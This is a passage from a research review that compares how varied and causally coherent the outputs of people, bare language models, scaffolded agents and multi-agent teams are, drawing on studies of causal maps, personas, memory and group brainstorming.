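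The task was to explain which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality. The researchers listed 13 features of a paper, such as its field, the number of authors and the estimated share of women among them. For each kind of inequality, contributors chose the five features they expected to be the best predictors and said whether each made a paper more or less likely to discuss it. They then explained their theory in writing and drew a causal diagram with typed arrows. Afterwards they saw which features were the best predictors in datasets of roughly 80,000 and 95,000 papers, and could revise their theories.

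GPT-5.5 counted the paths in each diagram, the arrows in the longest path and the latent variables, which are any factors other than the 13 features and the outcome, such as public awareness of a topic. A person independently coded 20 of the diagrams and matched GPT-5.5's counts on 17 to 19 of them, depending on the measure. The table shows the averages before contributors saw the results.

| Measure | People, race | Models, race | People, gender | Models, gender |
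|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 5.18 | 6.64 | 5.24 | 6.80 |
| Arrows in longest path | 2.14 | 2.64 | 2.03 | 2.60 |
| Latent variables | 2.15 | 5.16 | 1.94 | 5.52 |

Contributors chose five features, so a diagram with one path per feature would have five paths, close to the human average. The models' longest paths were only about half an arrow longer than people's. The number of latent variables differed more, so the models' extra complexity came mainly from naming more intermediate mechanisms. After seeing the results, the models increased their averages to more than eight paths and about seven latent variables, while people's diagrams did not change significantly.

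The extra complexity impressed readers but did not improve predictions. GPT-5.5 gave higher quality ratings to theories with more paths, and two professors who did not know the source of each theory also preferred the models' theories to people's. But complexity had almost no relationship with accuracy for either people or models. Li and colleagues also credit people with greater "predictive efficiency", because they achieved more accuracy per path. This adds little, since people and models had similar average accuracy on the five-feature predictions, so the measure favours people for using fewer paths.

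People's theories were more diverse than the models'. The average embedding distance between two people's written explanations was about 2.2 times the distance between two models'. However, the models' explanations were more than twice as long as people's, which may have made them look more alike. The researchers did not compare the diagrams with each other in this way.

The predictions are better evidence on this question because they don't depend on writing style and they record which features a contributor thought mattered and in which direction. The distance between two contributors ranges from 0, if they chose the same five features with the same directions, to 1, if they chose entirely different features. For race, the average distance was 0.51 between people and 0.24 between models. For gender, it was 0.38 and 0.20. The models therefore started from more similar features and directions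 than people did, although they built more complex theories.

This similarity reduced the benefit of combining their predictions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, individual people scored 0.411 and individual models 0.416 at choosing features for race. Averaging the predictions within each group raised the scores to 0.584 for people and 0.475 for models, since errors that differ can partly cancel out. The human lead was smaller for gender and could be due to chance. At predicting which pairs of features would matter in combination for race, individual models scored 0.400 and individual people 0.128, and averaging did not put people ahead.

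The diversity gap may partly reflect the choice of models. Nine of the 25 configurations were versions of GPT and five were versions of Claude, whereas the people came from many universities and disciplines. Each configuration completed the survey only once, so the study measures diversity between models but not how much one model's theories would vary if it repeated the task. All the models had already been through alignment training, so the study cannot show whether that training made them more alike.

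### Maps of other people's accounts

The contributors to that study mapped their own theories. In other studies, people and models map what someone else said or wrote, so the maps show how they interpret that account more than what they believe.

*InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 46 first therapy sessions. Two clinicians mapped the causes of the patient's problems, such as insomnia, in each session. They started with the problems and worked backwards, adding an arrow only if the transcript supported it. The paper's program, also called InsightFlow, used the small model Llama-3 8B to list the factors in the transcript and then to label each candidate causal link between two factors as true or false.

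The model's maps were similar in size to the clinicians' but somewhat more densely connected, with an average density of 0.29 (0.27 in the paper's abstract) compared with about 0.25. The clinicians tended to draw chains. If they thought that losing a job led to worry and worry led to insomnia, they would usually draw just those two arrows. The model often added a third arrow directly from job loss to insomnia. Its maps contained an average of 1.06 such triangles, while the two sets of clinicians' maps averaged 0.40 and 0.14.

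Gupta and colleagues attribute the extra arrows to the pairwise questions. A clinician asked whether losing a job caused a patient's insomnia might also say yes, even if the job loss caused it only through worry. The higher density is therefore weak evidence that the model has a richer understanding of causes than the clinicians. The researchers say their two-step procedure worked better than a single prompt, but give no density figures for single-prompt maps. The model also sometimes listed the same factor twice, as "increased stress" and "stress increasing", which made its maps larger without adding information.

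The maps also differed in emphasis. Clinicians organised theirs around one or two central factors and drew the strongest connections between a patient's problems and whatever kept those problems going. The model distributed its connections more evenly and gave more weight to recent events that might have triggered the problems.

The paper concludes that the model's maps fall within the normal range of disagreement between clinicians. The table shows average structural similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

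| Sessions | Two clinicians | Model and first clinician | Model and second clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of 23 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Second group of 23 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The conclusion fits the first group well. In the second, the model's maps resembled each clinician's less than the clinicians' maps resembled each other.

It is also unclear how many of the extra arrows were correct. Reviewers rated the plausibility of the model's arrows at about 3.4 out of 5 on average, but they agreed with one another at a rate close to chance. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) instead compared models' maps with reference maps using F1, a score that penalises both missing and wrong arrows and equals 1 for a perfect match. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.51 to 0.54, depending on how dense the reference map was. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model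 of the same size as InsightFlow's, scored only 0.29 to 0.33. Maps with feedback loops were no harder than maps without them.

*The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) gives a much smaller example using fuzzy cognitive maps, where each arrow between factors has a weight from −1 to 1. The weight shows whether the effect is positive or negative and how strong it is. A program can simulate the map in steps. At each step, it multiplies each factor's current value by the weights on its outgoing arrows, adds up the effects that reach each factor, and converts each sum into a new value between 0 and 1. A map with feedback loops may settle into a repeating cycle.

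Gemini 2.5 Pro and one person each mapped the same paragraph about misinformation and AI errors. Gemini's map had five factors and six arrows, and the person's had four factors and five arrows. The person's map was smaller but denser, with 5 of 12 possible arrows compared with Gemini's 6 of 20. In the simulation, both maps settled into the same two-step cycle for the factors they shared. The paper's model-made maps with 24 factors cover a whole newspaper article, so comparing them with the person's map would be misleading. More detailed prompts also changed the number of factors, reducing GPT-4.1's map of the article from 24 to 20 but increasing Gemini's from 12 to 15. The direct comparison is only anecdotal evidence because it covers one person and one paragraph.

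### Two causes and one effect

Other studies give everyone the same small causal map and test how they reason with it. The map is a collider, in which two causes lead to one effect, as when rain or a sprinkler makes a lawn wet. If the causes are independent, learning that the sprinkler was on should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of rain. But once they know the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Psychologists call this explaining away. People often do it less than the map seems to imply, and they often treat the two causes as related even when told they are independent.

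Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models the same 11 judgements that 48 students had made in an earlier experiment. Each judgement was a probability from 0 to 100, in a story about the weather, the economy or society. The stories did not say how common the causes were or how strongly they acted, so there were no correct numerical answers. The researchers looked instead for the causal beliefs that best fitted each model's answers, using this formula for the chance of the effect when both causes are present:

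1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that the effect occurs without either of them, through causes the story doesn't mention. If a cause is absent, its bracket is left out of the formula. The table applies the formula to two imaginary people who both believe that it rains half the time and that the sprinkler is independently on half the time.

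| Belief or judgement | Relies on the stated causes | Allows for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each stated cause (m) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of the effect without either (b) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Wet lawn with neither cause | 10% | 40% |
| Wet lawn with one cause | 82% | 70% |
| Wet lawn with both causes | 96% | 85% |
| Rain, if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off | 89% | 64% |
| Rain, if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on | 54% | 55% |
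| Explaining away (difference between the two rows above) | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Dettki and colleagues measured how closely a model followed the stated rule by subtracting b from the average of m₁ and m₂. This gives 0.7 for the first imaginary person and 0.1 for the second. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to the maximum of 1. A few models scored lower than the students when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, as the instructions said, while the students often did not.

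*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports that 27 of 30 models showed explaining away, and that 24 showed more of it than people did. The human level was only about 0.1.

Weak explaining away can be correct. The second person in the table calculates every probability correctly and still arrives at 0.09, because a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if many other things could have wetted it. The students may have reasoned similarly, since in real life there are usually other causes. However, allowing for other causes does not by itself explain why the students treated the two stated causes as related, because both imaginary people treat them as independent. The instructions didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, and Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected people and models differently.

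The researchers then added irrelevant text to the prompts, either filler or a sentence from one of the other stories. Many models showed less explaining away, and more of them treated the causes as related, although still less than the students did. The models' answers were also less consistent with a single set of causal beliefs, especially when random strings of characters replaced the names of the causes and effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed in any of these conditions. The students did not take these versions of the test, so the results cannot show whether people are harder to distract than the models.

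Asking models to reason step by step made many of them more consistent and largely restored explaining away when the prompt contained irrelevant text. It helped weaker models most. With the original stories, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's judgements and people's rose from 0.34 to about 0.85, roughly the level of the best models. However, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced explaining away in some models that already showed a lot of it, such as GPT-4o. Rule-following rose to about the human level or slightly above it in models that had scored below the students, but fell slightly in some of the strictest models.

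These results don't measure diversity, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which minimises differences between a model's repeated answers, and compared each model with a single benchmark for all the students. Some individual students may have followed the rule as strictly as the models did.

### The missing comparison

No known study collects causal maps from people, bare models and scaffolded agents on the same task. The theory-building study compared people with mostly bare models. It also included two versions of a customised GPT designed to help develop theories, but reported their results together with those of the other models. InsightFlow compared clinicians with a scaffolded model, for which a program divided the task into steps, but its density results don't include a bare model.

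Combining these results would not give a reliable ranking of all three, because the studies used different tasks, models and measures. Li and colleagues counted each chain of arrows as one path, whatever its length, while Gupta and colleagues measured the number of arrows as a share of all possible arrows. The pairwise questions may also have added arrows that the same model would not have drawn unprompted. Even a reliable ranking by complexity would not show which group's maps were the most diverse.

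Some studies compare two of the three groups on causal tasks that don't involve maps. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) asked adults and language models to discover which objects activate a machine. In some versions any one of the right objects is enough, while in others two must be present together. Earlier studies had found that adults tend to assume the first kind of rule, but adults who chose their own tests did well on the second kind too. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which language-model agents showed the same bias as adults in those earlier studies. *CausalGame* (2026) compared models with and without agent scaffolding in games with hidden causes. Scaffolding helped some models survive longer, but even successful agents rarely identified the causes.

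There is also no comparison of the causal maps of base and aligned models. The nearest study, *Correlation or Causation* (2025), tested base, supervised fine-tuned and DPO versions of Mistral-7B. It measured how much the model's answer depended on its written reasoning and how much it depended directly on the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning mainly strengthened the direct link from instruction to answer. DPO weakened that link, but also the link from reasoning to answer. These links concern how the model produces its answers, so they don't show how it represents cause and effect in the world.

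Alignment might also change how confidently a model states a causal belief. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) proposes that training for helpfulness makes models less careful about causal claims when users want practical advice, and that asking the models to reconsider the causal evidence restores their caution. If so, a causal map drawn from a model's advice would include causal links that the same model would express doubt about if asked directly.

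## Does a scaffold around one model widen its thinking?

Asking a model to reconsider its causal claims is about the simplest thing a scaffold can do. A scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can only change what the model reads and what happens to the text it writes, but those changes can be large. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a bare model's answers are a poor guide to the behaviour of an agent built on it. An agent reads a stream of messages and files instead of one short question, acts through tools instead of picking an option, and then has to deal with the results. They concede that this is an open empirical question. If they are right, an agent could be more or less varied than the bare model.

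### What a scaffold can change

The table lists the main parts of a scaffold and how each might add variety.

| Part | How it could add variety | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ask for an unusual answer, or one unlike the last | Answers the model can already give |
| Persona | Give each session a different character, so that sessions start in different places | Answers the model can already give, plus any facts in the persona |
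| Memory | Show the model its earlier answers, so that it can avoid repeating them | Answers the model can already give, plus a record of events |
| Planning steps | Have the model list several options before it develops one | Answers the model can already give |
| Tools | Look up a document, run a program or draw a random number | New information |
| Feedback from acting | Let different choices lead to different situations | New information |

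Each part of a scaffold could also reduce variety. A model that reads its earlier answers may imitate them, and a search tool may give every user the same top result.

The last column matters because drawing out a model's existing answers can't supply information it lacks. No persona will enable a model to report that a bus route closed last week. Tools can also fix some kinds of sameness that prompts may not. For example, a scaffold that called a random-number generator would correct GPT-4o's lopsided rolls of an imaginary die. The experiments below mostly vary instructions, personas, memory and planning steps, so they are better evidence about recovering answers a model already holds than about adding new ones.

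Personas can add variety even if each one makes the model more predictable. If every session gets a randomly chosen persona, the entropy of all the answers splits into two parts:

H(answers) = average H(answers within one persona) + I(answers, persona)

The last term, mutual information, measures how much knowing the persona narrows down the answer. It is zero if the personas make no difference. Suppose a model without a persona picks evenly among four ideas, so its effective number of answers is four. If ten personas each pick evenly between two ideas that no other persona uses, the effective number falls to two within each persona but rises to 2 × 10 = 20 across all the sessions.

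### Personas and planning steps

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction. People start from different places because each person knows a different part of the world, which the paper calls knowledge partitioning. People's early ideas also constrain their later ones, which psychologists call fixation. Deng and colleagues argue that models are also prone to fixation but lack knowledge partitioning.

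They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 separate sessions. Within a session, the model wrote one idea at a time and could see its earlier ones. GPT-4o then labelled every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product type. For example, it labelled a portable dumbbell set for holidays as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The three labels had 28 categories in total, which allowed 810 combinations.

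Some sessions had a creative persona, such as the founder of the yoga-clothing company Lululemon. Others had an ordinary one drawn at random from a public dataset, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. In a second experiment, the model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and then expanded them into full ideas. Deng and colleagues call this chain-of-thought prompting. The last column of the table shows how quickly a session reached new categories as it went on, with a maximum of three per idea.

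| Source of ideas | Combinations in 990 ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 1.02 |
| With creative personas | 164 | 0.99 |
| With ordinary personas | 208 | 0.88 |
| With revised titles | 162 | 1.35 |
| With ordinary personas and revised titles | 264 | 1.07 |

Ordinary personas made the first ideas more varied across sessions. In groups of ten sessions, those ideas covered an average of 8.7 categories without personas and 14.1 with ordinary ones, close to the human figure of 14.3. But within a session, the model reached new categories more slowly with an ordinary persona. It reached them faster when it revised titles, and using both methods produced the most varied set.

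The problem seems to be getting worse in newer models. When Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the first ideas from ten sessions without personas covered an average of only 4.2 categories. The minimum possible is three, so nearly all the sessions must have started with much the same product. The combined prompt still worked, producing 263 combinations with GPT-5.6 Sol and 274 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

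The study has no control with equal computation, and writing and revising titles generates extra text, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gain. With GPT-5.6 Sol, ten sessions of the combined prompt covered an average of 68 combinations, the same number as 99 sessions of the plain prompt. With Gemini, the two figures were also nearly equal, at about 63. The plain prompt therefore seems to need about ten times as many sessions to produce the same variety.

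Which part of the prompt produced the effect is harder to tell. The revised-title prompt combines planning steps with a direct request for distinct ideas, and the request alone might have been enough. The prompt also asked for all ten ideas at once, while the plain prompt asked for them one by one. When Deng and colleagues had the model write one idea at a time under both prompts, the combination still did best, but its lead over personas alone was smaller.

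The two kinds of prompt may not act on separate mechanisms either. Deng and colleagues conclude that revising titles reduces fixation and leaves partitioning unchanged. But revision nearly doubled the variety of first ideas with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 4.2 categories to 8.3, and reduced it with Gemini, from 9.1 to 7.1. The first ideas had already been revised when their variety was measured, so they no longer show where each session started.

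Eighty-three other people also each wrote ten short ideas and revised them, and their ideas became no more varied. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that models can follow an instruction to diversify better than people can. But the model had to make its ideas distinct from one another, while people had to make each idea as different as possible from its first version, so a person could follow the instruction perfectly and still finish with ten similar ideas.

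The claim that the combined prompt beats people also depends on the measure. On an embedding-based score, where higher means more varied, people's ideas scored 11.6 and GPT-4o's 10.1 with the combined prompt. The category counts are probably the fairer test, since people word the same idea in many ways, but those counts rely on a model's labels. A second model agreed with 77% of the labels.

Deng and colleagues found a gain in diversity, but they did not measure whether the additional ideas were useful or feasible, which they list as an open question. They also did not test whether the personas need to describe people. Murthy and colleagues found that shuffled sentences raised their diversity scores more than personas did, so a few random words at the top of each session might diversify the ideas just as well. This would be easy to test, and it would fit Deng and colleagues' view of a persona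 as a cue that moves the model to a different starting point.

### Several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that proposed typicality bias, offers a remedy that needs no list of personas. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, so everyone gets the same joke. If it is asked for five, the most typical reply is a list, which can include less common jokes.

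In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, and more capable models tended to gain more. It also improved results in simulated dialogue and on open-ended questions. These ratios can't be compared with Deng and colleagues' category counts, because the tasks and measures differ.

Zhang and colleagues report no loss of safety or factual accuracy, but these measures don't show whether the fifth joke is as funny as the first. That matters to a user who will see only one of the five. A reply with five jokes also takes about five times as much text as a reply with one, so a comparison using equal amounts of text should compare it with five separate requests.

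The method draws only on answers the model can already produce, and it puts some of the variety within a single reply rather than across replies. If every session produced the same list of five jokes, all users would still see the same five.

### More structure in a guessing game

A more elaborate scaffold might also make a model reason more like a person. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) tested this with a guessing game. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two thirds of the average wins. If they choose 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30, so the player who chose 30 wins. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. In an earlier experiment, only 23% of 298 people chose 0.

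Game theorists often describe a guess by the number of steps of reasoning behind it. Someone who expects a random opponent, whose guesses average 50, takes one step and says 33. Someone who expects the opponent to say 33 takes a second step and says 22. The number of steps, k, solves

50 × (2/3)^k = guess

The average human guess was 29.05, which works out at about 1.3 steps.

The researchers compared people with three kinds of artificial player. The first was a game-theoretic learning model that uses no language. It guessed 11.19 on average, or about 3.7 steps, and its guesses varied far less than people's. The second was a language model that chose a number in response to a single request. The third was an agent that made two requests, one to predict the opponent's guess and one to choose its own.

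They ran the language models with no profile, with a role (expert or novice) or with a full biography. In half the versions, the model also had to answer three questions about what kind of situation it was in, what kind of person it was and what such a person would do. With two models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 3.7, this made 24 configurations, plus the game-theoretic model. The table shows how far the average guess was from people's, in steps of reasoning. The game-theoretic model was 2.35 steps away.

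| Added to the prompt | Haiku, one request | Haiku, two requests | Sonnet, one request | Sonnet, two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.95 |
| Questions | 0.32 | 0.46 | 2.82 | 2.32 |
| Role | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| Role and questions | 1.26 | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| Biography | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Biography and questions | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 2.11 |

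The second request brought Haiku closer to people in four of the six versions, and the most elaborate version matched them almost exactly. The same request moved Sonnet further from people in five versions. Trencsenyi and colleagues observe that Sonnet tended to treat the game as a game theory problem, so more structure may have given it more opportunity to solve the game instead of playing as people do.

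This measure compares only averages, so an agent that guessed 29 every time would score almost perfectly. Trencsenyi and colleagues therefore also measured how far the guesses would have to move, on average, to reproduce the whole human distribution. Haiku with two requests and nothing added to the prompt came closest, at 14.3 points. The version that matched the human average was 16.1 points away. For Sonnet, the second request made the match worse in all six versions.

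The agents also had trouble reproducing the people who chose 0. Haiku rarely chose it, except in one version where it chose it 14% of the time. Sonnet chose it 52% of the time with one request and the three questions, and no more than 8% of the time with two requests. Across all configurations, a combined score for sophistication did not correlate significantly with any measure of likeness to people.

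More structure also made the agents less adaptable. When the researchers changed the permitted range to 100–200, adding the second request or the three questions reduced the share of valid guesses.

The study had no control with equal computation. The plainest version with one request averaged 189 tokens and the most elaborate version with two requests averaged 649, so some of the effect could come from writing more. Any gain was in similarity to people. The study did not measure how complex the agents' reasoning was, and a player who takes more steps than people do is less like them even if the reasoning is deeper.

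### Memory and predictable choices

In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only its memory. They turned 25 psychology experiments into interactive tasks and ran them with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. One version of each agent had no memory. The others each received the full history, the last six events, the six events most similar to the current one, or a set of summaries divided at surprising moments.

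An agent can reach situations that no participant ever faced, so there may be no human choice to compare. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on human data for each task to estimate how likely a person would be to make each choice. They scored an agent by the average log-probability the network gave its choices, then rescaled the score so that random choice scored 0 and people scored 1. Across 23 tasks, the average score was 0.66 without memory and 0.89 with it.

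That looks like a large gain in likeness to people, but the score also rewards predictability. On average, it equals

−(entropy of the agent's choices + D(agent, human network))

where D is the same KL divergence as in preference training. An agent can therefore raise its score by becoming more like people, which lowers D, or by becoming more repetitive, which lowers the entropy. Suppose people choose the left door 70% of the time. An agent that does exactly the same scores −0.61, while an agent that always chooses left scores −0.36, which is better.

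Cao and colleagues separated the two effects for DeepSeek and Qwen. In three of the four kinds of memory, 76% to 95% of the gain came from lower entropy. When the agents had the full history, their divergence from people fell from 0.200 to 0.146 for DeepSeek and from 0.166 to 0.136 for Qwen, though Qwen's fall could be due to chance. When the agents retrieved similar events instead, the divergence rose. Cao and colleagues conclude that memory mainly made choices more predictable, which seems right.

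The score can be misleading. In a task where players chose between doors, GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history scored 1.25, better than people. But it repeated its first choice of door 96% of the time, compared with about 50% for simulated human players.

Among the 17 tasks with a best answer, memory raised the share of best choices by 7.5 percentage points on average. The agents without memory are a useful control, but they read much less text. Extra reading is probably not the main cause of the higher likeness scores, because agents that saw only the last six events kept 79% of the gain with 9% of the prompt tokens that the full history used.

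Memory may still widen a search when a task rewards exploration. Cao and colleagues cite Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model explored well only when it both reasoned step by step and received a summary of its past results.

The same experiments give some evidence about feedback from acting. In four tasks, they compared agents whose choices took effect with agents that had to follow a prerecorded sequence. The agents would have departed from the sequence about half the time. In the task with doors, the options available at the second stage differed between the two conditions in 67% of rounds. An agent's choices can thus lead it to situations that a fixed prompt would never present. This doesn't show that repeated runs of the same agent reach different situations, and an agent that opens the same door 96% of the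 time probably won't reach many.

### Agents that stand in for particular people

Deng and colleagues used personas to make ideas more varied, so it did not matter whether a real retired politician would have had the same ideas. Researchers who simulate a population also need each persona to respond as that kind of person would.

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, cite earlier work as showing that alignment makes personas cluster near a norm. Their own results are more mixed. They created 300 imaginary employees with personality traits drawn from published human norms, and had one model write an account of six working days for each. Other models then read the accounts and rated each employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense of safety at work. Vaid and Whillans analysed the ratings from 34 of these models.

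In 26 of the 34, the ratio of variation between employees to variation within each employee was roughly the same as in humans. On this measure, the personas did not collapse into one typical employee. But the researchers supplied the spread of personalities in their inputs, so the models only had to preserve it.

The models did much worse at relating an employee's mood to the events of the day. They usually got the direction right, but the correlations were about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published studies of people. Vaid and Whillans link the weak correlations to the loss of diversity from alignment. Their experiment cannot test that explanation, because it did not compare base and aligned versions of the same model. The weak correlations appeared at every level of capability, and all the models had read the same accounts. If the model that wrote those accounts gave bad days too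 little weight, every model that read them would have produced weak correlations, however varied its thinking. Having several models write the accounts would help separate the two explanations.

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) gave personas much richer information. Twelve people in the UK helped build agents to represent their views on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey, and the person then corrected it, added to it and tested the agent in an interview. Participants supplied details that a model would be unlikely to guess. One, for instance, would rather be cold than give up beautiful windows.

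Each person and their agent then separately answered questions about new situations. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's. Some people chose "neither" when asked whether they supported a proposal, but no agent did, and the agents more often expressed strong views. On a question that asked for a number, people's answers varied widely while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. The agents did best on questions where people agreed with one another, which is where a personal description matters least.

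Adding more detail did not always help. The agents kept supporting a cheaper energy tariff for poorer households until the researcher told them specifically that the person they represented preferred other kinds of help. After that correction, one agent opposed a similar proposal on which the person it represented was neutral.

Fell treats the numbers as illustrations because the study included only twelve people. The study also didn't test GPT-5 without the descriptions, so it cannot show whether they made its answers more varied. They may have made the answers much more varied while still leaving the agents more uniform than the people. The study does show that a persona with accurate personal information can still fail to reproduce a person's judgements.

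Ten of the twelve nevertheless strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Several thought its answers were better than their own, and some changed their minds to match. One participant, who had opposed automatic control of appliances, decided after reading the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by outside companies. This may have been an insight, but if people shift towards the views of agents that mostly agree with one another, their own views could become more alike. None of the twelve could have noticed this, because each saw only their own agent.

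## Do several agents together cover more ground than one?

Each of Fell's agents worked alone. Other scaffolds have several agents discuss a task in different roles, in the hope that together they will think of things one agent would miss. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence on whether teams outperform single agents as mixed and highly dependent on the task. Teams may cover little extra ground because their agents are often copies of the same model.

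### Counting independent opinions

Suppose n agents each estimate a number and a program averages their estimates. If their errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the average is one agent's variance divided by n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, it is instead

one agent's variance × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A smaller team with independent errors would do equally well. The size of that team is the effective number of independent opinions:

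n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten agents and r = 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more agents barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here.

| Agents | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Running copies of a model in separate conversations doesn't make their errors independent. Each copy's error combines a mistake the model tends to make on that question with random variation from sampling. Averaging the copies' answers reduces the random part but not the shared part, whose proportion of the variance is r.

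The formula assumes that every estimate gets equal weight and that all the errors have the same variance, with r as the average correlation over all pairs. It also leaves out constant bias. If every agent guesses ten too high on every question, their average is also ten too high, whatever r is. The formula doesn't apply directly to votes, or to teams in which a judge picks one answer. It also concerns accuracy rather than variety. A team whose effective number of opinions is near one could still suggest many different ideas, so claims about the variety of ideas need a direct measure of variety.

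### Groups that write research proposals

To measure ideas directly, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 AI topics, such as robotics and causal reasoning. Most experiments used groups of three copies of DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0.7. Each group discussed a topic for several rounds and then produced one joint proposal with a hypothesis, a method and an experiment plan.

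The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each arrangement and compared the resulting proposals. This measured whether separate groups arrived at different ideas, not how many ideas came up in one discussion. Their main measure was the Vendi score, the embedding-based effective number that Karouzos and colleagues also used. They checked it against average embedding distance, distance from the average proposal and a count of repeated phrases. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the Vendi score matched their judgements 87% of the time.

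The table shows the scores for five kinds of group, along with quality ratings from DeepSeek-V3 itself.

| Roles in the group | Vendi score, all topics pooled | Vendi score within a topic | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 2.75 | 7.88 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without set roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 |
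| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the pooled scores, on which the students did best and the experts worst. On neuroscience, for example, the experts' proposals repeatedly combined multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses, while the students' ranged from memory replay in the hippocampus to alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

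But the pooled score also counts differences between topics. A group could score well by writing the same robotics proposal every time, as long as it differed from the group's proposals on other topics. The within-topic score is more relevant to someone with one problem to solve, but the ranking on that score depends on which of two conflicting figures for the senior researchers is correct. One appendix gives 3.09, while the differences reported in another imply 1.66. The higher figure seems more likely, because new runs at other temperatures gave 3.39 and 3.45, and 1.66 is also the score the paper reports for groups of GPT-5.1. If the higher figure is correct, the senior researchers were the most varied group within a topic, ahead of the students.

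### Leaders, blind writing and group size

Chen and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes more from how the agents interact than from any weakness of the model. In support of this, groups of senior researchers without a leader scored higher than leader-led groups at all three temperatures tested, by 0.60 to 0.81. Transcripts suggest this is because the leader began by assigning each collaborator a direction, and the collaborators mostly stayed within it. The collaborators opened with deferential phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and opened with disagreement in fewer than 1%.

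Seniority alone made little difference. In discussions without a leader, the researchers varied whether the agents were senior or junior and whether their instructions were directive or open-ended. All four versions scored between 2.87 and 3.09, with the senior agents slightly ahead. But having a leader can't fully explain low variety, because the experts from different fields had no designated leader and scored even lower.

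The researchers also varied which messages agents could see. In one arrangement, called the nominal group technique, agents wrote their first contributions without seeing anyone else's. In another, agents split at random into small groups each round and saw only their own group's messages. Blind writing made the start of the discussion more varied, and small groups kept agents criticising one another for longer. The paper concludes that such arrangements consistently increase diversity, but results in its appendices contradict this for the finished proposals. The table gives within-topic scores.

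| Group | Every agent reads the whole discussion | Blind first round |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, doctoral students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Blind writing lowered the senior researchers' score on all 20 topics and made no clear difference for the students. It did help GPT-5.1 compared with the paper's standard discussion format, which scored only 1.66. The results were probably weak because each group still merged its contributions into one proposal. Independent first drafts won't make separate groups' proposals differ if every group merges its drafts in much the same way.

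Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the average within-topic variety score by only 7%, from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents, find that it falls from 1.03 to 0.47, and take this as a sign that additional agents increasingly overlap with existing ones. The division is misleading because the score describes 50 finished proposals, and there is no reason for it to grow in proportion to the number of agents behind each one.

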